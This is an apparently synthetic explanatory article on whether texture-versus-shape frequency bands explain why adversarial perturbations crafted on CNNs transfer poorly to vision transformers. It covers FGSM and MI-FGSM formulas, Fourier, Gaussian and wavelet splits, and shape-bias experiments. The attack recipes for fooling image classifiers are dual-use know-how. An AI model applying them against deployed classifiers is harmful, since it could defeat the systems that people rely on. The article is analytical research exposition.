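# Frequency bands in adversarial perturbations and the transfer gap between CNNs and vision transformers

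## Transfer attacks and the argument from texture and shape

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, unnoticeable to most people, that an attacker makes so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. A perturbation computed on one model often works on another, so the attacker does not need access to the classifier under attack. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Perturbations computed on a convolutional neural network (CNN), the older of the two main designs for image classifiers, usually fool other CNNs but fail far more often on vision transformers (ViTs), the newer design. This difference is called the CNN-ViT transfer gap. A popular explanation is that CNNs recognise objects by texture and ViTs by shape, that texture and shape sit in different frequency bands of an image, and that a perturbation made on a CNN therefore mostly changes the band that ViTs rely on less.

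### What the two kinds of model compute

CNNs and vision transformers both take an image as a grid of numbers and return a score for each class on a fixed list. Most research on the transfer gap uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A typical input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

A CNN slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across an image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The resulting map shows where the image matches the filter's pattern, and the next layer applies its own filters to that map. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of CNNs, whose 50-layer member, ResNet-50, is a common starting point for transfer attacks. Its first layer has 64 filters of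 7 × 7 pixels. Sixteen blocks follow, each with a 3 × 3 layer between two 1 × 1 layers, while the map shrinks from 112 × 112 positions to 7 × 7. The network then averages over all positions, and a last layer turns the averages into class scores. Between the first layer and the final averaging, no layer reaches further than one grid step in any direction, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only gradually, as layers stack up and the grid gets coarser.

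Unlike a CNN, the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches and feeds them to a transformer, the kind of network that language models use for words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so ViT-B/16 (the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches) cuts a 224-pixel square image into 196. The model turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, adds a learned vector for the patch's position, and puts one extra vector in front of them. The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with a self-attention step followed by a small network that handles every patch separately. The model classifies the image from the final state of the extra vector.

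Self-attention is where patches exchange information. Learned matrices turn each patch's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the layer computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av,$$

where $z$ is the whole sequence of patch vectors and $D_h$ is the length of a query. The entry $A_{ij}$ measures how well the query of patch $i$ matches the key of patch $j$. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one, so the output for patch $i$ is a weighted average of the values of all the patches. Distance appears nowhere in the formula. A patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer.

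Each attention unit, or head, in a ViT can use information from the whole image, but not all of them do. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information after training. Some heads in the lowest layers covered most of the image, others stayed consistently local, and the average distance grew with depth. So a CNN has locality built into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn from data which patches belong together.

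### The limit on each pixel and the signed gradient

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with a different picture. The usual limit is $\|x^{*}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and $x^{*}$ the altered one. This means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is 16/255, which lets each value go up or down by at most 16 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. The limit does not restrict how many pixels change. It also does not restrict spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across the image, so a broad, soft blotch and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard can both use the same $\epsilon$.

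Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can alter a network's output. The model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. The total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because on average its contributions cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for this attack to work, and changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a CNN, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

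Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs one formula:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $J$ is the loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to $y$. For each colour value in the image, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

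One big step is crude, since the gradient at $x$ may no longer be a good guide once the image has moved. The iterative version takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time. It is nearly unbeatable on the model that supplies the gradients but transfers worse than the single step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, dealt with this by letting the attack accumulate its past gradients. Their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, starts from $x_0^{*}=x$ and $g_0=0$ and repeats two updates:

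$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{*}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{*}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{*} = x_t^{*} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing by the sum of absolute values puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients count. At $\mu = 1$, which worked about best in their tests, $g$ is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. The image cannot leave the permitted range if $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, but larger steps can take it outside, so the attacker then clips it back.

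If one colour value has scaled gradients of +3, −1 and +2 (in arbitrary units) over three steps, the plain iterative attack moves it up, down and up. With momentum, the running sums are +3, +2 and +4, so the attack moves it up all three times.

Dong and colleagues compared the three attacks on Inception v4, using gradients from another CNN, its predecessor Inception v3. FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, the plain iterative attack on 22.8%, and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. In their account, greedy steps run into small pockets of error specific to one model, much as a model can overfit its training data, and steadier steps avoid them. Successive perturbations did point in more similar directions with momentum. They also note that steadier steps make the perturbation larger overall within the same $\epsilon$, which may by itself help it transfer.

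### Surrogate, target and transfer success rate

The surrogate is the model whose gradients the attacker uses, and the target is the unseen model the attacker wants to fool. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, including its weights (a "white-box" setting). The target is a "black box", and in a pure transfer attack the attacker does not send it any trial images. The attacks discussed here are also untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success.

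The transfer success rate is the percentage of adversarial images made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. For a set $S$ of such images and a target $f$,

$$\text{transfer success rate} = \frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{x^{*}\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{*})\neq y\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the target is wrong and 0 if it is right. The choice of starting images affects the number. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly before the attack. Other experimenters require only that the surrogate was right, in which case some of the "successes" may be images that the target would have got wrong anyway.

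*Season* by Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and runs MI-FGSM for ten steps with $\epsilon = 16/255$ on 5,000 images that the surrogate classifies correctly. The attack succeeds on 90.4% of images against ResNet-101 and 29.3% against ViT-B/16, a gap of 61 percentage points. But ResNet-101 is about as similar to ResNet-50 as another network could be, since the only difference is that one group of layers contains 23 blocks instead of 6. The gap is smaller with a less closely related CNN. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) runs the same attack from ResNet-50 on a different set of 1,000 images and reports success rates of 57.9% on VGG-16, an older CNN, and 14.5% on a ViT, a gap of 43 points. Both experiments show a gap, but its size depends heavily on the choice of models and images.

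### The argument in five premises

The standard explanation for why perturbations transfer, which Dong and colleagues repeat, is that different models learn similar boundaries between classes, so a perturbation that pushes an image across one model's boundary tends to push it across another's. Some difference between CNNs and ViTs must then explain the gap. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) give the usual explanation in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of how transformers fail. They write that adversarial images do not transfer easily between the two architectures, and that this suggests CNNs emphasise local textures while ViTs capture global relationships.

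Texture here means a surface pattern that repeats across patches of an image, such as fur or brickwork. Global shape means the outline and overall arrangement of an object. The high band and the low band are the parts of an image, a gradient or a perturbation above and below some stated cutoff frequency. With these terms the argument has five premises:

1. CNNs rely on texture, and ViTs rely on shape.
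2. Texture lies in the high band, and shape lies in the low band.
3. A surrogate's gradients carry the surrogate's own preference, so a CNN's gradients are strong in the high band.
4. Each architecture is fooled mainly through the band it prefers.
5. Treating the two bands separately therefore improves transfer from CNNs to ViTs.

Premises 1 to 4 explain the gap, and premise 5 is the practical conclusion that attack designers draw from them. Wang and colleagues assert all five in *Season*, but most other papers assert only one or two.

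"Rely" in premise 1 could mean cue preference or feature reliance. Cue preference is which cue decides the answer when shape and texture point to different classes, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Feature reliance is how much accuracy on ordinary images falls when a cue is weakened. A CNN might classify the cat as an elephant and still lose most of its accuracy on ordinary photographs when their shapes are scrambled, which would count against the premise only in the second sense. If a difference between CNNs and ViTs disappeared when both had the same training, that would count against the premise in either sense, because the difference would come from the training rather than the architecture.

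The link between cues and frequencies in premise 2 is often treated as obvious. *IDATA* (2026), which presents an attack built on an image diffusion model, assigns global structure and object shape to low frequencies and local texture to high ones, so it perturbs only the low-frequency part of the model's internal representation. Filtered images can test this assignment. It does not hold if people or models can still make out an object's outline with the low band removed, or identify a coarse texture with the high band removed. The premise would be nearly as weak if the assignment held at one cutoff but failed at another equally reasonable one.

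Premise 3 can be tested by measuring how the gradient's energy divides between frequency bands. Wang and colleagues report a ratio of high-band to low-band energy of 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. Evidence against the premise would be a ratio that varies as much among CNNs as it does between CNNs and ViTs, or a high-band excess with a cause unrelated to texture. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a paper on attacking language models that accept images, cites earlier work for a similar but separate claim, that the part of a gradient specific to the surrogate lies mainly in the high band. High-frequency perturbations would then transfer poorly from any surrogate, whereas premise 3 requires the dominant band to change with the architecture.

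Premise 4 infers which perturbations can fool a model from which frequencies the model uses. That does not follow, because a model could classify ordinary photographs by their low frequencies and still misclassify them when someone adds high-frequency noise. The natural test confines perturbations to one band at a time and compares the damage on CNNs and ViTs. If both bands worked about equally well on both architectures, the premise would fail. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports this kind of result for vision-language models. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 400 samples, low-band and high-band attacks each scored 79% or more on both of the paper's measures of success. The experiment had no CNN for comparison, and its attacks were not transferred from a CNN surrogate, so it does not settle whether the premise holds for image classifiers.

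An attack that splits the gradient into frequency bands tests premise 5 directly, but only if the baseline uses the same surrogate, $\epsilon$ and number of steps. It would count against the premise if the attack did no better than the baseline on ViT targets, if the improvement vanished with other CNN surrogates, or if an attacker could match it by changing step sizes without separating frequencies. Success would still leave the other four premises open, because splitting a gradient and rescaling its parts changes the attack in several ways at once, and any of these changes might cause the improvement.

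## What frequency bands are, and how far they match texture and shape

Premise 2 is that texture lies in the high-frequency band and shape in the low-frequency band. People can see texture and shape in a photograph, such as a cat's fur and outline, but a frequency band depends on the chosen calculation and cutoff. The same detail can fall in different bands under different choices.

### An image as a sum of waves

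The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that covers the whole image. A colour image has three channels, and each gets its own transform. For one channel of $M \times N$ pixels, with the value $x(m,n)$ at row $m$ and column $n$, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, give the formula

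$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}.$$

The whole numbers $u$ and $v$ count the cycles that the wave completes down and across the image. Dividing them by $M$ and $N$ gives the frequency in cycles per pixel. (Values of $u$ above $M/2$ stand for the negative frequencies $u-M$, and likewise for $v$.) The fastest possible wave along a row switches between light and dark at every pixel, which is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or 112 cycles across a 224-pixel image. For a slanted wave, the overall frequency is

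$$r=\sqrt{(u/M)^2+(v/N)^2},$$

so a checkerboard, which switches at every pixel in both directions, has $r \approx 0.71$.

Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its magnitude $|F(u,v)|$ is the strength of the wave, and its phase is the position of the wave's crests. The rows 4, 0, 4, 0 and 0, 4, 0, 4 have the same magnitude at every frequency and differ only in the phase of the alternating wave. Similarly, sliding an object across a plain background changes the phases but not the magnitudes. The arrangement of an object's edges therefore depends heavily on phase. Splitting an image into low and high bands does not separate phase from magnitude. Attackers can also target phase directly, and *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, 2024) reports that transformers are especially vulnerable to phase changes at low frequencies.

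The energy of an image is the sum of its squared values. If you multiply two waves of different frequencies pixel by pixel and add up the products, you get zero, which is what it means for them to be orthogonal. When you square a sum of waves, the cross-terms between different frequencies therefore vanish, and the energy of the image is the total of the energies of its waves:

$$\sum_{m,n}x(m,n)^2=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|^2.$$

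This makes it possible to say what share of an image's energy lies in a band, provided that the band has a sharp boundary.

### Hard masks, Gaussian blurs and wavelets

A hard circular mask splits an image's frequencies into low and high bands with a sharp cutoff. It keeps every frequency inside a chosen radius, sets the rest to zero, and transforms the result back into an image. Chen and colleagues vary the radius to see how models respond, using a scale on which 1.0 means 0.5 cycles per pixel. At 1.0, the circle touches the sides of the square of possible frequencies, and about 21% of the frequencies still lie outside it, in the corners. No frequency belongs to both bands, so the low and high parts are orthogonal and their energies add up to the energy of the original. However, the sharp cutoff leaves faint ripples beside every edge in the image.

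A Gaussian low-pass filter is a blur. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that fall off in a bell curve, and the high part is the residual, meaning whatever the blur removed. Wang and colleagues split the surrogate's gradient $g$ this way in *Season*:

$$g^{L}=K_\sigma * g,\qquad g^{H}=g-g^{L}.$$

Here $K_\sigma * g$ is the blurred gradient. The blur uses a bell-curve filter with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of one pixel, which covers five pixels in each direction of the grid. Wang and colleagues call the low part structural and the high part textural. They prefer a blur to a hard mask because the blur keeps each part of the gradient close to where it arose.

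The price is overlap. A blur multiplies each wave by some weight $H$ between 0 and 1, which leaves the residual with the weight $1-H$. Both parts then contain the wave, and the product of the two parts is $H(1-H)$ times the wave's energy instead of zero. The full account is

$$H^2+(1-H)^2+2H(1-H)=1.$$

At $H=1/2$, the low and high parts each hold a quarter of the wave's energy, and the other half is in the cross-term, which belongs to neither part. *Season*'s filter reaches $H=1/2$ at about 0.19 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 5.3 pixels. Near that frequency, the "structure" and the "texture" contain the same waves at about the same strength.

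Wavelets also avoid the sharp cutoff, but they keep the bands orthogonal. A wavelet split applies a pair of short filters, one for averages and one for differences, and keeps every second result from each. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, takes the pixels two at a time. From the pair 4, 0 it stores the average, 2, and half the difference, also 2. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses wavelet packets, which split every band in two at each round, so three rounds produce eight bands. *IDATA*, the diffusion-based attack that perturbs only low frequencies, uses one low band and three high bands at half the original resolution, the layout of a single two-dimensional wavelet split.

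The Haar averages and differences are orthogonal, but they overlap in frequency. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, each contains half of a wave's energy. Whether an edge appears in the high band also depends on its position. In the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, every pair contains two equal values, so all the differences are zero and the edge is absent from the high band. If the edge moves by one pixel, one pair becomes 0, 4, and the edge appears in the high band.

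### A split worked by hand

A three-pixel blur with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) shows how ordinary image content divides into frequency bands. It replaces each pixel's value with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

In the repeating row 4, 0, 4, 0, the blur gives 0/4 + 4/2 + 0/4 = 2 at each pixel with the value 4, and 4/4 + 0/2 + 4/4 = 2 at each pixel with the value 0. The low part is therefore 2, 2, 2, 2, and the residual is +2, −2, +2, −2. The split is perfect because the row contains only a constant, which the blur passes in full, and the fastest possible wave, which it removes entirely.

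The row 4, 2, 0, 2 repeats half as fast. Its low part is 3, 2, 1, 2 and its residual is +1, 0, −1, 0. Subtracting the constant 2 from the low part also gives +1, 0, −1, 0, so the two "bands" contain the same wave. This happens because the filter has $H = 1/2$ at 0.25 cycles per pixel.

A single edge differs from both. Take the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, and assume it continues unchanged beyond both ends. The blur turns it into 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, and the residual is 0, 0, 0, −1, +1, 0, 0, 0. The low part still has a dark side and a light side, with a softer border between them, while the high part shows exactly where that border is. An outline in a photograph is a chain of such edges, so it has high-frequency content however large and simple the object is.

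The low part holds most of the energy, though. Measured around the row's average of 2, the original has an energy of 32 (eight pixels, each 2 away from the average), and the residual has an energy of 2. Premise 2 is right about large shapes in the sense that their energy lies mostly at low frequencies, but the precise position of their borders depends on the high ones.

### Why an energy ratio needs its cutoff

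Wang and colleagues report energy ratios of 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, but they do not give the frequency cutoff they used, so the absolute values cannot be interpreted.

White noise makes this easy to see. It assigns each pixel an independent random value, and on average its energy is the same at every frequency. The possible frequencies form a square with sides of one cycle per pixel, from −0.5 to 0.5 in each direction. A hard mask of radius $r$ covers an area of $\pi r^2$ of that square (as long as $r$ is at most 0.5), so the ratio for white noise is

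$$\frac{E_{\text{high}}}{E_{\text{low}}}=\frac{1-\pi r^2}{\pi r^2}.$$

With a radius of 0.125 cycles per pixel, the circle covers 4.9% of the square, and the high band has about 19 times as much energy as the low band. This large "high-frequency preference" belongs to a signal with no preference at all. It arises because there are many more fast waves than slow ones. The ratio changes quickly with the cutoff:

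| Cutoff (cycles per pixel) | Cycles across a 224-pixel image | High-to-low energy ratio of white noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 131 |
| 0.125 | 28 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 4.1 |
| 0.34 | 76 | 1.75 |
| 0.41 | 92 | 0.88 |

White noise can reproduce either model's ratio if the cutoff is chosen to match. If Wang and colleagues used the same cutoff for both models, as they presumably did, ResNet-50's gradient did have relatively more high-frequency energy than the ViT's. But a ratio above 1 does not show that high frequencies dominate a gradient in any meaningful sense. If the ratios came from *Season*'s own Gaussian split, white noise would have a ratio of about 9, and both models' gradients would be smoother than noise.

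A cutoff in cycles per image also corresponds to different wavelengths in pixels depending on the image size. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), the source of the cutoff in the top row of the table, counts everything above a radius of 11 cycles per image as high-frequency. On a 224-pixel image, that includes waves up to about 20 pixels long. On the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a small benchmark that Chen and colleagues use, the same cutoff would include only waves up to about 3 pixels long.

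### What the sign step does to a band

The sign step in FGSM and MI-FGSM adds frequencies that were not in the gradient, so filtering the gradient to one frequency band does not confine the perturbation to that band.

Suppose the gradient along a row is a smooth sine wave that repeats every 20 pixels, at 0.05 cycles per pixel. With a cutoff of 0.125, all of it lies in the low band. Its sign is +1 for ten pixels and −1 for the next ten, which is a square wave. For a wave much longer than a pixel, the square wave is close to the sum

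$$\mathrm{sign}(\sin\theta)=\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta+\frac{\sin 3\theta}{3}+\frac{\sin 5\theta}{5}+\dots\right).$$

The first term, called the fundamental, is the original wave. A sine wave's average energy is half its squared height, so the fundamental has $\tfrac12(4/\pi)^2 = 8/\pi^2$, or about 0.81. The square wave has an average energy of 1, since every value is +1 or −1. The remaining energy, about 19%, is therefore at three times the fundamental's frequency, five times, and so on. In this example those frequencies begin at 0.15 cycles per pixel, so all of that energy falls in the high band.

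Taking the sign can also leak energy from high frequencies into the low band. For example, the sign of the sum of two equally strong waves, at 0.20 and 0.25 cycles per pixel, includes new waves at 0.15 and 0.10 cycles per pixel. The wave at 0.10 is below the cutoff.

*Season* splits the gradient first and then takes the sign of each branch separately. The low-frequency component it adds to the image is a sum of sign patterns with sharp borders, which contain high frequencies. Keeping the perturbation in one band would require filtering it again after the sign step, which would change how close each pixel came to the limit $\epsilon$. Any improvement from *Season* is therefore stronger evidence about two ways of processing a gradient than about two bands of a perturbation.

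### Stripes, outlines and silhouettes

Premise 2 works best for a large, smooth object with a fine surface texture, such as a cat that fills most of the picture. The hairs repeat every few pixels, and the body is a broad light or dark area. The premise fits other common cases poorly.

Broad stripes are a texture, since they repeat across the surface, but they can have a low frequency. If a zebra fills the picture and its stripes repeat every 32 pixels, their main frequency is 0.03 cycles per pixel, which is in the low band at every cutoff in the table above. In a photograph of the same zebra from eight times as far away, the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, or 0.25 cycles per pixel, which is above the 0.125 cutoff. The same texture can therefore fall in different bands depending on the distance of the camera.

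Fine contours, by contrast, are part of an object's shape but have much of their energy at high frequencies. The spokes of a bicycle wheel and the legs of a wading bird, for example, may be only a pixel or two wide. A straight line one pixel wide on a plain background spreads its energy evenly over frequencies from 0 to 0.5 cycles per pixel in the direction perpendicular to the line, so three quarters of the energy lies above 0.125. A low-pass filter meant to keep only shape would severely weaken such lines.

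Silhouettes have no texture, but they have energy in both bands because their borders are edges like the one worked out above. The low band contains a blurred version of the object, and the high band contains its outline. Either may be enough to identify the object, depending on how much identification relies on small features such as ears or handles.

Zhang and colleagues pair texture with high frequencies and shape with low ones when they describe earlier research. When they describe their own bands, they assign colour, brightness and general structure to the lowest band and edges to the others. An object's outline is both part of its shape and an edge, so it falls in the low frequencies under the first description and in the higher bands under the second.

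Applying premise 2 to an attack takes a further step, because the attack splits a gradient rather than a photograph. The low-frequency part of a cat photograph shows a blurred cat, while the low-frequency part of a gradient shows which broad areas of the image the attacker should brighten or darken to raise the surrogate's loss. Those areas need not follow the cat's outline, and a gradual change of brightness across its fur might raise the loss by affecting how the network responds to the fur. The low-frequency part of a gradient is smooth, but calling it "structural" is an interpretation that needs its own evidence.

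### What common filters remove

Burgert and colleagues measured how much several standard filters change high-frequency energy and edges in 800 ImageNet photographs. They wanted to weaken texture or shape selectively before testing people and models on the filtered images, so they needed to know what each filter removes.

The high-frequency score is the share of a filtered image's energy above the cutoff of 11, divided by the same share in the unfiltered image. Edge similarity compares maps of edge strength before and after filtering. Gradient correlation compares the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is more sensitive to fine edges. A score of 1 on any of the three means no measured loss.

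| Filter | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local means | 0.690 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Median filter | 0.316 | 0.584 | 0.429 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Box blur | 0.148 | 0.436 | 0.289 |
| Patch rotation | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |
| Patch shuffling | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

The Gaussian blur here has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, twice that of *Season*'s filter, and removes about 69% of the high-frequency share. Edge similarity stays at 0.744, but gradient correlation falls to 0.579. The difference probably comes from the edge detector used for the similarity score, which spans 11 pixels and so is largely insensitive to a blur of this size. The blur removes fine contours along with most high-frequency energy, but coarse contours remain, as premise 2 predicts.

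A bilateral filter also averages neighbouring pixels, but it gives little weight to neighbours whose brightness or colour is very different. It can therefore smooth the fur on either side of an outline without averaging across the outline. Burgert and colleagues chose it as their main way to suppress texture because it gave the best balance between removing texture and keeping shape. It keeps about half of the high-frequency share, compared with 31% for the Gaussian blur, and its gradient correlation is much higher, at 0.855. Part of the difference may be that it smooths less. But across the five smoothing filters, the more high-frequency energy a filter removes, the worse the fine edges match, with the median filter and the Gaussian blur as the only pair out of order, so a filter that preserves outlines has to preserve some of the high band.

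Patch shuffling, by contrast, disrupts arrangement by cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and putting the pieces back in random order. Edge similarity drops to 0.205, while the high-frequency score stays at its maximum of 1. Burgert and colleagues cap the score there, so it cannot show any extra high-frequency energy from the new seams between patches. Shuffling does damage shape by rearranging the broad light and dark areas, which are low-frequency content, as a defender of premise 2 could point out. But it also moves every fine edge, which a measure of total high-frequency energy cannot detect. Patch rotation, which turns each piece in place, gives a similar result.

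These measurements cannot confirm the other half of premise 2, that texture lies in the high band, because Burgert and colleagues include high-frequency variation in their definition of texture. They score texture by high-frequency energy and the variance within small windows, so a zebra's broad stripes would hardly count. They also acknowledge that the filters reduce a cue without completely removing it, and that shuffling and smoothing may add artefacts.

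### The frequencies that people and networks use

Critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, leaves a photograph's own frequencies in place and adds noise to one band at a time. If noise in a band makes an object hard to recognise, the viewer was probably using that band. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 people and 76 neural networks this way as they sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck.

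They turned the photographs grey, lowered the contrast to 20%, and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its top frequency was double its bottom one. For each band, they found the noise strength that lowered accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and called it the viewer's channel. The curve has a centre, a width in octaves, and a peak that reflects how little noise the viewer tolerates at the most sensitive frequency.

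The human channel was one octave wide and centred at about 40 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found channels of about the same width for letters, which have shape but no texture. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide, so noise at higher and lower frequencies that people could ignore still disrupted the networks.

Subramanian and colleagues then compared the channels with each network's shape bias, the share of images with conflicting cues that it classified by shape. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Width alone explained 29% of the variation between networks, and width, centre and peak together explained 51%. Frequency and cue preference are related, but not in the way premise 2 requires. If shape lay in the low band, the viewers with the strongest preference for shape should have the lowest channels. People choose shape on about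 99% of images with conflicting cues, yet the fitted curve for ResNet-50 is centred at 39 cycles per image, almost exactly where the human curve is.

In the same fits, ViT-B/16's channel is centred at about 34 cycles per image, a fifth of an octave lower than ResNet-50's, and is about 3.5 octaves wide, compared with 4.0 for ResNet-50. Both differences are smaller than the fitting errors. The main text gives a width of 2.3 octaves for a ViT-B, which does not match the fitted values in the supplement. The models differ more in noise tolerance. At its most sensitive frequency, ViT-B/16 withstands about 1.8 times as much noise as ResNet-50, though this estimate is also rough. With only four noise strengths, the thresholds are so coarse that ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have identical fits.

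On a 224-pixel image, the human channel, one octave around 40 cycles per image, runs from 28 to 56. A cutoff of 0.125 cycles per pixel, or 28 cycles per image, would put the entire channel in the high band, the band assigned to texture in premise 2. But the frequency labels appear to be approximate, because the supplement lists the highest-frequency noise at 112 to 224 cycles per image, and a 224-pixel image cannot hold more than 112 along a row. If all the labels are an octave too high, the human channel runs from 14 to 28, just below this cutoff but still above the cutoff of 11 that Burgert and colleagues use. The match between people and ResNet-50 does not depend on the labels, since both were tested on the same noise.

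Some evidence links texture to high frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues cite experiments by Lieber and others in which people relied mainly on high frequencies to tell patches of natural texture apart. Subramanian and colleagues' own results on shape bias are correlations, and they say further experiments are needed to establish whether the frequency channel causes the preference for shape. They also note that adding noise to a band and removing the band give different results in people, so a channel measured with noise does not predict how well people recognise filtered photographs.

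## Tests that set shape against texture

Premise 1 is that CNNs rely on texture and ViTs on shape. Most tests of this premise measure cue preference, using images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The best-known test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), and papers still cite its scores as evidence that the two architectures process images differently. Later experiments showed that the scores depend heavily on training, and a 2026 critique questions whether they measure preference at all.

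### Making a cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, knife and oven. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no such distinctive surface, so they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly, because if a network can't recognise a texture on its own, choosing a shape over that texture isn't evidence that it prefers shape.

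They then merged objects and textures by style transfer, which runs both pictures through a trained CNN. The method takes the "content" of the object photograph from the network's filter maps, which record where each pattern occurs. It takes the "style" of the texture picture from a table called the Gram matrix,

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p}F_i(p)\,F_j(p),$$

where $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. Each entry shows how strongly two filters respond at the same places, added up over the whole picture. The sum discards the positions, so the matrix describes which patterns occur together but not where. Style transfer adjusts the pixels of a new image until its filter maps resemble those of the object and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture.

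Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture. They left 80 of these out of the score because the shape and texture belonged to the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. A fixed mapping converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16.

If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

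$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture do not count. People scored 95.9%, slightly below Subramanian and colleagues' figure. AlexNet, an early CNN, scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Shown a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 ranked "Indian elephant" first, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

Geirhos and colleagues also set shape against texture without style transfer, by cutting object silhouettes out of texture pictures. The CNNs' preference for texture was weaker on these images, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how an experimenter combines the two cues.

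### The same network with different training

To test whether the preference for texture came from the architecture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's texture no longer helps to identify it. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. They concluded that ImageNet had caused the preference, since the architecture had not changed.

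BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, helps explain why ImageNet would have this effect. The correct class was among its top five answers for 70.0% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the stylised ones. Small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network can do well there without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

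The network trained on stylised images was also worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on blurred photographs, although it was better on almost every other distortion. On a standard benchmark of image corruptions, its error score for out-of-focus blur was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain many high frequencies and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges. This is some evidence against premise 2, because a network with a much stronger preference for shape seems to have depended more on the high band.

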